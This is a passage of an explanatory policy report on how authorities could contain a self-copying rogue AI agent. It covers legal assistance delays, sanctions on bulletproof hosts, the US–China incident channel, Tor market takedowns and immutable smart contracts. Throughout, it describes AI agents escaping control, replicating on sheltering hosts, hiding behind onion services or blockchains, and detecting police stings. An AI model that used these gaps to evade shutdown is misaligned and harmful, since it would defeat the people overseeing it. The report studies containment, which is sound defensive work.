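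Newer estimates are no shorter. ComplexDiscovery gave an average of about ten months in August 2026, and PolicyRisk gives 12 to 24 months. Either the procedure has barely sped up since 2013, or people are still repeating the old measurements.

A request for legal assistance is far too slow to contain an agent that copies itself. In the ten months a request can take, a single copy that makes a new one every four days would make about 75. The request may still identify whoever launched the agent or, if the host has kept the relevant records, lead to other copies.

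A country can use legal assistance to obtain hardware as well as data from abroad. On 13 October 2026 Dutch police seized a server from an Amsterdam data centre at the request of the United States, according to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request*. The server belonged to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that provided email and web hosting to activists and journalists. The US Treasury had imposed terrorism sanctions on the collective on 26 August, alleging that its services supported violent antifascist groups.

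The sanctions closed the service before police took the server. The American registry that runs .org suspended the collective's domain, financial firms restricted its accounts, and the collective announced its closure after 11 days. Police seized the server 48 days after the sanctions. American control over a registry and much of the payment system thus worked faster against an Italian organisation than a treaty request did against a server in Amsterdam. The Treasury also did not need a court's approval to impose the sanctions.

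Criminal process requires a crime, but as in civil lawsuits, there may be no human wrongdoer. Police can start by investigating unknown persons while a human attacker remains possible, but a foreign court could refuse to continue assisting once police find that the agent escaped without human help.

### Faster routes

In the European Union, police can use a European Investigation Order, which takes up to 120 days, according to ComplexDiscovery. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025) notes that neither this order nor mutual legal assistance was designed for electronic evidence. Governments have since agreed on several faster routes, mostly for obtaining data.

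| Route | In force? | Who is bound | Can it stop a server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24/7 contact network | Yes | Parties to the Budapest Convention | No; it preserves data and helps police arrange a formal request |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Yes, with Britain and Australia | Governments in the agreement; providers must obey the issuing country's law | No, data only |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Yes, since 18 August 2026 | 26 EU states and providers serving customers there | No, stored data only |
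| Budapest Convention's second protocol | Not as of spring 2026 | Nobody until it takes effect | Not directly, though its emergency procedure could speed up a seizure request |
| UN cybercrime convention | No | Nobody until it takes effect | Yes, but through a formal request to the other state |

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires each party to keep a contact point that foreign police can reach at any hour. The contact point can quickly arrange for a host to preserve its records, but the foreign police then have to send a formal request to see them. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

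In a UN study held by the Cyber Policy Portal, 60 per cent of countries in Africa, the Americas and Europe reported having a channel for urgent requests, compared with 20 per cent in Asia and Oceania. The survey is more than a decade old, but Russia and China are still outside the Budapest Convention.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows the United States to make agreements with other countries that let police on each side send orders directly to providers on the other. The first two, with Britain and Australia, took effect in October 2022 and January 2024. Foreign police can't use these agreements to target Americans, so they might not be able to use them against an agent whose account is in an American's name.

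The e-Evidence Regulation goes further by setting deadlines. A judicial authority in one EU state can order a provider's representative in another to hand over or preserve data. Denmark is exempt. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* includes communications companies, domain-name and IP-address services, and certain cloud services among the providers covered. The provider has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. A provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to HaystackID.

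An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, including one caused by an attack on critical infrastructure. An agent that disabled a hospital would qualify, but one that quietly copied itself on rented servers probably would not. If each copy makes a new one every four days, it would make an average of 2.5 in ten days, while about one copy in twelve would make another in eight hours.

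These orders cover only data that the provider already holds when the order arrives, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes. Police would need new orders to follow an agent's later movements. ComplexDiscovery reported in August 2026 that most EU states had not fully passed the accompanying laws and that the rules for conflicts with US law were still unsettled. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands, where police have seized many of the servers that sanctioned hosts used.

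The second protocol to the Budapest Convention would let police ask foreign registrars and providers directly for customers' details, and would speed up help between governments in emergencies. It needs five ratifications to take effect. Fifty-two states had signed it by the spring of 2026, but Costa Rica's ratification in April was only the fourth, according to the Council of Europe.

The UN convention could eventually include states that reject the Budapest Convention. Russia first proposed it, and Belarus was among the states that signed it in October 2025, according to Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, the Dutch government's treaty record. It would also create its own contact network. But UNODC, the UN's crime office, says the convention needs 40 parties to take effect, and in April 2026 Vietnam became only the third to ratify it, according to Viet Nam News.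 Even once it is in force, a state could refuse a request it considered harmful to its sovereignty or security.

None of the legal routes now in force lets police in one country switch off a server in another. Data obtained through these routes may still lead police to copies of the agent on hosts that are willing to act.

### Hosts that refuse to cooperate

A bulletproof host is a hosting firm that knowingly ignores abuse complaints and legal requests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), the bulletproof host Virtualine advertised a plan for customers who were the subject of an official police request it had received. Under the plan, Virtualine would move the customer's servers to a shell company with no link to Virtualine and switch them back on. A treaty request that named Virtualine would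 then reach a company that no longer held the server.

The United States announced the seizure of Virtualine's main domain on 27 October 2026. Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* that the tracing company TRM Labs cautioned that the seizure didn't show the operator had stopped working or that customers had lost their servers. The Justice Department noted that Virtualine was still hosting one of the sites at issue.

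Since 2025, governments have relied heavily on sanctions against such hosts. Sanctions freeze a host's assets in the country that imposes them and bar companies there from doing business with it. A sanctioned host should therefore lose its bank accounts, data centre space and upstream internet connections, even if its own government protects it.

The United States, Britain and Australia announced sanctions on 11 February 2025 against Zservers, a Russian host that served the ransomware gang LockBit. The next day, Dutch police seized 127 of the company's servers in an Amsterdam data centre, according to The Record's *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers*. This speed depended on preparation. SecurityWeek reports that the authorities had begun investigating a year earlier.

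Aeza, based in St Petersburg, had more time to react. Its customers included the operators of Lumma, the password-stealing malware. The United States sanctioned Aeza and a British front company on 1 July 2025. Nineteen days later, the security company Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's internet addresses begin moving to another British company, Hypercore. Britain and the United States did not sanction Hypercore until 19 November, four months after the move began.

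The same day, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg host, and its director. He had run the business for almost a decade, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*. The agency expected sanctions to make it harder for such hosts to serve criminals, but it reported no server seizures in its announcement. In July 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russians and the bulletproof hosting services they ran, over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. Charges restrict where the defendants can travel, but they don't shut down servers in Russia.

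Stark Industries, a hosting provider, appeared two weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and soon became a major source of attacks on European targets. The European Union sanctioned its Moldovan owners and their company, PQ Hosting, on 20 May 2025. News of the plan had leaked 12 days earlier, and Stark had already begun moving its Russian infrastructure to another company by 10 April, according to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*.

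After the sanctions, Stark's business continued as THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found that the sanctions had also missed a second Dutch company, MIRhosting, which connected Stark to the internet. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective".

The sanctions did, however, give Dutch police grounds to act almost exactly a year later. On 18 May 2026, investigators arrested the two men behind WorkTitans and MIRhosting and seized more than 800 servers. The men allegedly supplied resources to sanctioned parties, which was an offence only because of the sanctions. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that MIRhosting's owner denies supporting cybercrime and says that the customers and equipment moved before the sanctions took effect.

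Both Zservers and Stark's successor kept servers in the Netherlands, which has good data centres and fast connections. A host can register its company in one country and bank in another, but police can seize its servers in any cooperative country, which makes a safe haven harder to run than the term "bulletproof" suggests.

Even a partial reduction in havens would slow an agent's spread. In the earlier example, one new copy in ten landed on a host that never removed it, and the number of copies doubled about every 28 days even if all other hosts removed theirs immediately. If only one in a hundred landed on such a host, doubling would take about nine months.

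A year passed between the sanctions on Stark and the seizure. In that time, the copies would multiply more than 8,000-fold at one in ten, if the havens had room for them, but only about 2.5-fold at one in a hundred. Seizing 60 per cent of the copies each year would cancel the slower growth.

Limited access to advanced AI chips may further restrict safe havens. Bulletproof hosts mainly sell ordinary servers, and US export controls bar the sale of advanced AI chips to Russia, so a Russian host could more easily shelter an agent's harness than a large model. If the harness relied on a model service elsewhere, that service could still cut it off.

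### Would a protective state shelter a rogue agent?

Legal cooperation from Russia or China depends more on whether the government wants to help than on having a treaty. The United States signed legal assistance agreements with both countries around 2000. Britain's then foreign secretary, David Lammy, accused Russia of letting cybercriminals "run rampant" within its borders, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

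The argument for cooperation is that a rogue agent also threatens the state that shelters it. Russian-speaking ransomware gangs commonly avoid Russian victims, which gives Moscow less reason to stop them, but an agent that nobody controls could attack a Russian bank as readily as an American one. The government couldn't direct the agent either, so sheltering it would bring much of the danger and little benefit. In the RAND exercise, American players also wanted to work with China once they suspected a rogue agent.

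Aeza offers some support for this argument, because Russia acted against a protected business when the harm was inside Russia. Russian police arrested two of Aeza's three owners for hosting BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market, before the United States imposed any sanctions. Aeza's hosting of ransomware gangs had apparently not led to such arrests.

The third owner of the hosting company Aeza ran it while the other two were away, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Russia had punished people without closing the host. With a rogue agent, shutting down the servers would matter more than punishing their owners.

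Governments can use disputed attribution as an excuse to do nothing, though sometimes their doubts are justified. If Washington asked Moscow to disconnect a server in St Petersburg, Russian officials might suspect an attempt to disable a legitimate business or one of their own intelligence operations. They could examine the server themselves, but Washington would have to trust their findings. A state could also launch an attack and blame it on a rogue agent.

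Hosts may also accept rogue agents as customers because they pay. Virtualine's advertising banned material involving children, yet the Justice Department alleges that it knowingly hosted such a site and ignored notices from police in Germany, Canada and Australia. A rule against rogue agents might go unenforced too. According to Kapko, a Russian drug market provided nearly 44 per cent of Virtualine's direct payments in 2026, so a host could accept even customers whose crimes harm Russians.

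The strategic value of a stolen model could be a stronger temptation than hosting fees. If a copy of an American company's best model turned up on a Chinese or Russian server, an intelligence service might stop the running agent, report a successful takedown and keep the files to use later. A government might also tolerate an agent as long as it mainly harmed a rival. Stark is a similar case, since the European Union linked its owners to Russia's campaign against Europe.

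A state that shelters a rogue agent seems most likely to cooperate with foreign authorities if the agent has visibly attacked that state, and least likely if the agent is small, pays its host and causes problems only abroad. Most early rogue agents would probably be closer to the second case.

### The US–China incident channel

China matters more than Russia here because it has far more AI chips. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's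 preferred name for AI, but the Chinese version of the text refers to AI incidents.

If an AI agent went rogue, such a channel could achieve in an hour what takes months through a treaty request. One government could give the other the addresses of the attacking servers, state that it was not behind them, and ask the other to disconnect them. Each side could still decide whether to act, because the published wording sets up a way to communicate but doesn't require either side to remove anything.

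The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents was still only a concept in late September, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. The governments had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and China did not want either side to set the definition alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States, but China had not clearly said who would answer on its side. The channel would be useful for a takedown only if someone at each end could quickly get a hosting company to disconnect a server.

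The definition matters because many AI incidents involve no rogue agent. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026 after an AI-generated analysis wrongly indicated that it was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. A senior analyst stopped the operation. Huxiu suggests that this incident led to the channel, although neither government has linked the two. If the governments design the channel around such military mistakes, it may connect defence officials who have no contact with cloud companies.

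Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

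## Police seizures of Tor onion services

Treaty requests, sanctions and calls to another government work only if police know where a server is. An onion service, a site reachable only through the Tor network, hides its server's location. Police have still closed several of the largest illegal markets run as onion services, though most had been open for years by then.

### How the server stays hidden

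Police can trace an ordinary domain name to its registrar and host, but they cannot do this with an onion address. The service's software generates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the public key, written as a long string of letters and digits ending in ".onion", serves as the address. No registrar sells these addresses and no registry lists them, so police cannot order anyone to suspend one.

Visitors reach the server through relays, machines around the world that mostly volunteers run. The Tor Project, which develops the software, describes the process:

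1. The server picks three relays as introduction points. It connects to each through a chain of relays, so the introduction points don't learn where it is.
2. The server signs a list of its introduction points with its private key and uploads the list to a directory spread across the network.
3. A visitor who has the onion address downloads the list, checks the signature and picks another relay as a meeting point.
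4. The visitor tells the server about the meeting point through one of the introduction points.
5. The server connects to the meeting point through a chain of its own, so six relays now separate it from the visitor.

Each relay knows only the machines directly before and after it, so no single relay can link the visitor to the server.

The company hosting the server could still switch it off, but the onion address doesn't reveal which company that is. The private key works on any machine, so an operator with a backup can reopen at the same address on a new server, and police who capture the key can run the site themselves.

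### How police found six drug markets

| Market | Opened | Seized | Time open | How police got in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | February 2011 | October 2013 | 2 years 8 months | Undercover work and operator error |
| Silk Road 2.0 | November 2013 | November 2014 | 1 year | Undercover work |
| AlphaBay | December 2014 | July 2017 | About 2½ years | Operator error |
| Hansa | 2015 | June 2017 | About 2 years | A tip, a host's help and payment tracing |
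| Hydra | 2015 | April 2022 | Over 6 years | A host under a judge's order |
| Archetyp | 2020 | June 2025 | Over 5 years | Payment tracing and digital evidence |

Silk Road was the first large drug market to combine Tor with bitcoin. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) cites an FBI estimate that its sales reached about $200 million. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) recounts that agents bought items on the site and used both new accounts and the accounts of users who had begun cooperating with them. The site's founder, Ross Ulbricht, had promoted it on a public forum under a nickname that he later used in a post containing his personal email address. The FBI said the site's login page had leaked the server's real address, though some security researchers doubted this. Agents arrested Ulbricht while he was logged in as the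 administrator.

Silk Road 2.0 opened about a month later. SecurityWeek reports that police traced its alleged operator after agents infiltrated its staff. Police closed the site in November 2014 as part of Operation Onymous, in which police from the United States and 16 European countries arrested 17 people.

Europol first announced that the operation had seized more than 410 onion services. Within days, an FBI spokesman explained that police had taken roughly 400 addresses belonging to a dozen or so sites, according to the Daily Dot. Europol later lowered its figure to about two dozen sites. Nik Cubrilovic, who catalogued the seized addresses in *Large Number of Tor Hidden Sites Seized by the FBI*, found that many were clones or scams. Onion addresses are free to create, so the number seized is a poor measure of how many servers have stopped. Seizing 400 onion addresses used by rogue agents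 might stop only a few copies of the agents.

*Operation Onymous* quotes Europol's cybercrime chief, Troels Oerting, who would not say how police had found the sites because "we want to do it again and again and again". One method later became public. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had run relays that exploited a flaw in Tor, which the Tor Project fixed in 2014. A US judge confirmed in 2016 that police had used a subpoena to obtain from them the network address of a Silk Road 2.0 staff member.

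AlphaBay grew much larger than either version of Silk Road. It had more than 200,000 users and handled at least $1 billion in transactions, according to IBTimes UK's *Hidden websites seized*. Its founder, Alexandre Cazes, revealed his identity in the market's first weeks, when its welcome emails to new users included his personal email address. Thai police arrested him on 5 July 2017, and the site went offline.

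The Hansa investigation began with a tip about a server's location. Dutch police obtained data from the host, but the operators then moved the site. A bitcoin payment led police to the new host, in Lithuania. German police arrested the two administrators, and on 20 June 2017 Dutch police secretly took over the market.

Hydra, a Russian-language market, was the largest of the six by sales. (Operation Onymous had closed an unrelated, much smaller market also called Hydra.) German police heard in 2021 that its servers might be in Germany, spent months identifying the hosting company, and presented it with a judge's order. On 5 April 2022 they seized the servers, along with bitcoin worth about €23 million. They arrested nobody in Germany, but the market did not return.

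Investigators used financial tracking and digital evidence to identify the people behind Archetyp, a drug marketplace with more than 600,000 users, according to Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025). About 300 officers in five countries then arrested eight people, including the administrator. Police found him at his home in Barcelona, according to Euronews' *Alleged operator of major darknet drugs platform charged in Germany* (2026). He confessed in a Frankfurt court in September 2026, according to ntv's *Betreiber des größten Darknet-Drogenmarkts gesteht vor Gericht* (2026).

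Apart from the Carnegie Mellon episode, the known methods mostly bypassed Tor's protection. Police exploited an operator's mistake, infiltrated the staff, traced a payment or approached a hosting provider.

### What happened to the trade

After Silk Road closed, its dealers quickly moved to rival markets. Within six weeks, the number of dealers had doubled on one market and more than quadrupled on another, according to earlier research that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni review.

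Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied Operation Onymous in more detail. Their data came from an independent researcher's copies of five markets, three of which police had closed. The copies covered the 41 weeks up to the operation and the 21 weeks after it, and included 7,280 dealers. They used the number of customer reviews as a proxy for sales.

Sales fell for about nine weeks, including on the two markets that police had left alone. Sales then rebounded and ended far above their earlier level, while prices barely changed.

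| Where dealers sold before the operation | Still selling after 4 weeks | Still selling after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 89% |

The operation therefore seems to have driven out most dealers who had relied on a market it shut down, while others took over their trade. But Décary-Hétu and Giommoni matched dealers by name, so they counted a dealer who returned under a new name as having quit. Their copies of the markets were also incomplete, and they relied on visible trends instead of statistical tests.

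*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tested for a change, using almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. The number of vendors fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, a police operation across 17 countries, and by 910 after Evolution, then the largest market, closed in 2015. Evolution's administrators had shut it and stolen their customers' money.

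Results over longer periods are similar. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) tracked bitcoin payments on 31 markets between 2013 and 2019. Police raids and scams abruptly closed 24 of them, but total trade fell only temporarily each time because users moved to other markets. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* found that vendors of stolen data moved between markets along much the same routes before and after a police operation.

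Hydra's closure had a larger effect, probably because the market had dominated its region. The tracing company Chainalysis estimated that revenue across all darknet markets fell from $3.1 billion in 2021 to $1.5 billion in 2022. Successors, including BlackSprut, soon took over much of Hydra's trade.

Police now also pursue the users of closed markets. In Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, they arrested 354 vendors and buyers who had traded on Archetyp and four other markets that were already offline. Europol still lists the rapid replacement of closed markets as a current trend, according to *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026). *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* (Lahousse, 2026) describes police as targeting the market first and then its customers.

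### Why Hansa's closure had a different effect

Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days before closing it. During that time, the FBI shut down AlphaBay without saying it was responsible, and many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa. New registrations at Hansa rose eightfold, according to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*.

The police had switched off message encryption, so they could read the delivery addresses buyers sent to sellers. They passed about 10,000 addresses outside the Netherlands to Europol, according to *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (2017). On 20 July they closed the market and announced the operation. The following February, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2018) announced that officers had used information from Hansa to visit suspected buyers.

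Van Wegberg and Verburgh measured the effects at Dream Market, the biggest surviving market. New users there rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. They then traced the history of all 220 vendors who joined in July and August 2017, using a search engine that linked vendors by username or encryption key.

About half of the new vendors came from AlphaBay, 2 per cent from Hansa and 8 per cent from both. The other 40 per cent had no traceable history. Of the 131 vendors with a traceable history, two-thirds had kept both their username and their key.

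The timing suggests that the two closures had different effects. Vendors from AlphaBay arrived in large numbers right after it closed, and most kept their old names. After police revealed that they had been running Hansa, the number of arrivals from Hansa stopped growing and more vendors appeared without a history. Some were probably old vendors who had abandoned their identities, along with the reviews that brought them customers. The Hansa operation had given vendors reason to believe that police already knew who they were.

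The evidence is suggestive but limited. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer vendors would have come from it anyway. Van Wegberg and Verburgh also couldn't tell a genuine newcomer from a vendor who had successfully started over, and they followed the market for only about two months. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023), which covered many more markets, also found significant falls in the number of sellers after the combined operation. However, it can't separate Hansa's effect from AlphaBay's.

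### If the operator is an AI agent

In most of the six cases, police arrested the person in charge. The arrests gave them access to passwords and running machines, and removed people who could have rebuilt the sites. One AlphaBay administrator who stayed free reopened the market under the same name in 2021.

With a rogue agent, there may be nobody to arrest. Police could get some of the information an arrest would provide by capturing a running copy before the contents of its memory are lost, because the copy must hold whatever keys it is using. But any other copy with the same private key could reopen the service at the same onion address. Hydra is the closest precedent, because police closed it by seizing its servers and it didn't return. But its operators, unlike an agent, had reason to fear prison if they tried again.

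Police were also far too slow to control anything that copies itself. Even Silk Road 2.0 stayed open for a year, about 90 times the four-day average lifetime in the earlier example. Seizing an onion service would make more sense if many copies depended on it, for example as a shop or meeting place. But many agents would have no use for an onion service, as with domain names.

If copies did meet at an onion service, capturing it would tell police less than sinkholing an ordinary domain, because Tor hides visitors' IP addresses. Police would have to learn about the copies from the messages they sent, much as Dutch police learned buyers' delivery addresses on Hansa.

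An agent that runs its own copy of a capable model is harder to hide than a drug market, because it needs AI chips, while a drug market can run on an ordinary web server. Police looking for the agent could therefore concentrate on companies that rent out such chips. These companies can often see which customers connect to Tor, because the network publishes the addresses of most relays. Tor use alone is weak evidence, since newspapers run onion services to receive tips, but police could narrow the list of suspects by looking for customers who use Tor and also keep a GPU busy day and night.

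Agents also make mistakes like those that exposed the market operators. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the agents left stolen credentials in their files. Copies that share software and notes may all make the same mistake, so finding it once could expose many servers.

Payment mistakes can expose people years later. Dream Market closed in 2019, but in May 2026 German police arrested a man over its funds. He had allegedly used the money to buy gold bars and had them sent to his home, according to the IRS's *German citizen charged with laundering funds linked to prominent darknet marketplace*. Payments for a rented server could expose an agent in the same way.

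Police could also adapt the Hansa method by secretly running a GPU rental service that appears to ask few questions, then closing a similar service so that its customers look for another. Agents that moved to the police service would reveal their wallets, their accounts elsewhere and perhaps the locations of other copies. But Dutch police let illegal sales continue on Hansa for 27 days. If each copy of an agent made 0.25 new copies a day and none were removed, the number of copies would grow about 850-fold in that time. Police would have to stop the copies on their own machines from spreading while they watched, and a capable agent might notice.

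## Smart contracts and permanent storage networks

Police can close an onion service once they find its server. The machines that store a program on a public blockchain are much easier to find, but there are thousands of them, each with its own copy, and switching one off does not affect the others.

### Why nobody can delete them

Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, consisted of about 7,500 computers when Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues studied it in *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024). The author of a contract can build in a way to change it or switch it off. If the author leaves this out, or gives it up later, the contract is immutable, and removing it would take a change to Ethereum itself that most of the people running its computers would have to adopt. Most of them adopted a change in 2016 to reverse a large theft, and some who objected carried on with a separate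 blockchain.

A contract does nothing on its own. It runs only when somebody sends it a transaction and pays a fee.

Storage networks hold files instead of programs. The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is one of the largest. As Balduf, Keizer and colleagues explain in *The Cloud Strikes Back* (2023), IPFS calculates a file's address from its contents, so the address does not indicate where the file is. Any machine can offer a copy, and a machine that downloads a file offers it to others by default. Files on IPFS are not permanent, because a file disappears when the last machine holding it stops storing it.

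The Arweave network tries to store files permanently. The uploader pays once, and most of the fee goes into a reserve that pays operators to store data in the future. An operator can refuse to store a particular file, but the file survives as long as others accept it.

Most people reach these contracts and files through services run by companies. A gateway fetches a file from IPFS and passes it to an ordinary web browser. A blockchain data service lets programs read the blockchain without storing their own copy.

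| Layer | Who controls it | What they can block | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immutable contract or a stored file | Nobody | Nothing | – |
| The machines holding it | Thousands of owners, many of whom rent from cloud companies | Their own copy | All the other copies |
| Gateways and data services | Mostly companies | Requests made through their service | Other services, and direct connections to the network |
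| Websites and wallet software | Developers and companies | Their own site or app | The contract, for users who can reach it another way |

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

The longest test of blocking the outer layers began in 2022, when the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixing service on Ethereum. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a contract and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves that they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to, and withdraws the ether to a new address. If a thousand deposits are waiting, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the right one. Paid intermediaries called relayers usually submit the withdrawal, because a new address has no ether to pay the transaction fee. The developers made the contracts immutable in 2020.

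Thieves used Tornado Cash heavily. The attackers who stole $625 million from the Ronin Bridge in March 2022 sent hundreds of millions of dollars through it, according to *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026). On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, alleging that it had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Americans could no longer lawfully deal with the listed contracts.

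The contracts kept working, but the businesses around them reacted within days. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving the contracts. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) adds that major wallets disabled access or displayed warnings and that data services refused to pass on requests. Seven of the ten biggest relayers stopped and never came back, according to *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data.

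Estimates of the fall in use range from 72 to 97 per cent, partly because researchers compared different periods. Brownworth and colleagues give the 72 per cent figure, for average weekly transactions up to the end of 2023, and Wu and Bear give the 97 per cent figure, for daily transactions. Cristodaro and colleagues found a fall of more than 90 per cent within a month on each of three blockchains, two of which had weaker ties to American companies than Ethereum did. They suggest that the same wallet software, with the same access restrictions built in, served all three.

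Bitquery's counts for Ethereum show the fall and what followed:

| Period | Deposits per day | Ether in the contracts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 247 | 213,623 |
| October–December 2022 | 33 | 100,862 |
| April–June 2023 | 45 | 126,097 |
| July–December 2025 | 159 | 316,375 |
| 1 July–12 August 2026 | 358 | 273,304 |

Researchers disagree about whether money returned to the contracts while the sanctions were in force. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the contracts' balances kept falling. Brownworth and colleagues, Wu and Bear, and Bitquery all found that deposits exceeded withdrawals after the initial rush of withdrawals, so money probably did start to return.

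The remaining users were harder to trace. The share of depositors who had received their funds from a centralised exchange, where a know-your-customer check is likely, fell from about 14 per cent before the sanctions to less than 3 per cent afterwards. Wu and Bear also cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of the volume before the sanctions was legitimate, and a later study which found that attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78 per cent of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025. The sanctions therefore drove away lawful users more effectively than thieves. They still made the thieves easier to pick out, because Tornado Cash hides each user less well when fewer people use it.

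### The companies that assemble blocks

A transaction takes effect only when it appears in a block. Specialist firms called builders choose the transactions for most Ethereum blocks, and 12 of them built about 79 per cent of the blocks that Brownworth and colleagues examined. If all builders had refused Tornado Cash transactions, they could have nearly stopped the service without changing the contracts.

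Instead, the share of blocks containing such transactions generally rose after the sanctions. In August 2023 a court upheld the sanctions, and some large builders then began leaving the transactions out. Two builders came to produce more than half of the blocks that included them. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile. But when most builders refuse a transaction, they only delay it until a willing builder produces a block, and earlier research they cite found that these delays lasted seconds.

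Some block builders kept processing the transactions even though blocks containing them earned lower fees, so money doesn't seem to explain their choice. Brownworth and colleagues attribute it to principle and to doubts about whether the sanctions applied to builders. A clear order might therefore persuade more builders to refuse transactions from a rogue agent, which would also have fewer defenders than a privacy tool.

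### The appeals ruling and the prosecutions

Six Ethereum users had sued the Treasury a month after the sanctions. They lost in August 2023 but won on appeal in November 2024. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreigners' property, and the appeals court held that the immutable contracts were not property, because no one could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The court left it to Congress to change the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025.

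Cristodaro and colleagues saw no recovery by June 2025, but Bitquery found that deposits rose 69 per cent in April and that the number of depositing wallets more than doubled. Both findings could be right, because a 69 per cent rise from such a low level still left use far below its peak.

By July 2026 the monthly number of deposits into Tornado Cash had reached a record, though nearly two-thirds were of the smallest size and carried less than 1 per cent of the ether. About a third fewer people were using the service than before the sanctions, and the hundred largest depositors supplied 42 per cent of the ether, up from 24 per cent. On the busiest day of that month, one thief moved $44 million through the service in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

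Prosecutors could still pursue the developers. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in Amsterdam within days of the sanctions, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. He appealed. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions (Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*). He is awaiting a decision on his request for an acquittal, and his retrial on those charges is due to begin on 26 April 2027 (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). Neither case could switch off the contracts, though both may discourage other developers from writing similar ones.

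Sanctions worked as well as they did because they deterred users, and a mixer needs many users to hide where funds came from. A rogue agent that used a contract to store notes for its own copies would need no other users, so deterring the public would not affect it. Malware is a closer comparison for such an agent than a mixer is.

### Malware that gets its orders from a blockchain

Glupteba was a botnet of about a million infected Windows computers. Its operators hid the addresses of backup control servers in Bitcoin transactions, where the infected computers could look them up if the usual servers went offline. In December 2021 Google sued two alleged operators and worked with hosting companies to take the control servers down. Google later reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78 per cent. But the security company Nozomi Networks found a new Glupteba campaign that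 had begun in June 2022. The takedown had removed the servers, but the operators could still publish the addresses of new ones on the Bitcoin blockchain, which nobody could seize.

In October 2025, Google described two groups that stored malicious code itself in smart contracts. One, which Google linked to North Korea, targeted software developers with fake job offers. The other planted a small program on hacked websites to fetch the rest of the code from a contract, and Google found about 14,000 web pages carrying this program. The groups made their contracts updatable, but only by themselves. The North Korean group updated one contract more than 20 times in four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per update. In January 2026, the security company Group-IB reported that a ransomware program called DeadLock read the addresses of its relay servers from a contract on another blockchain, Polygon.

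These groups still depended on services that defenders could reach. The North Korean malware read the blockchain through commercial data services instead of keeping its own copy. When Google contacted those services, some quickly blocked the malware's requests, while others did not reply. Website owners could remove the planted code, and hosts could switch off the servers that received stolen data.

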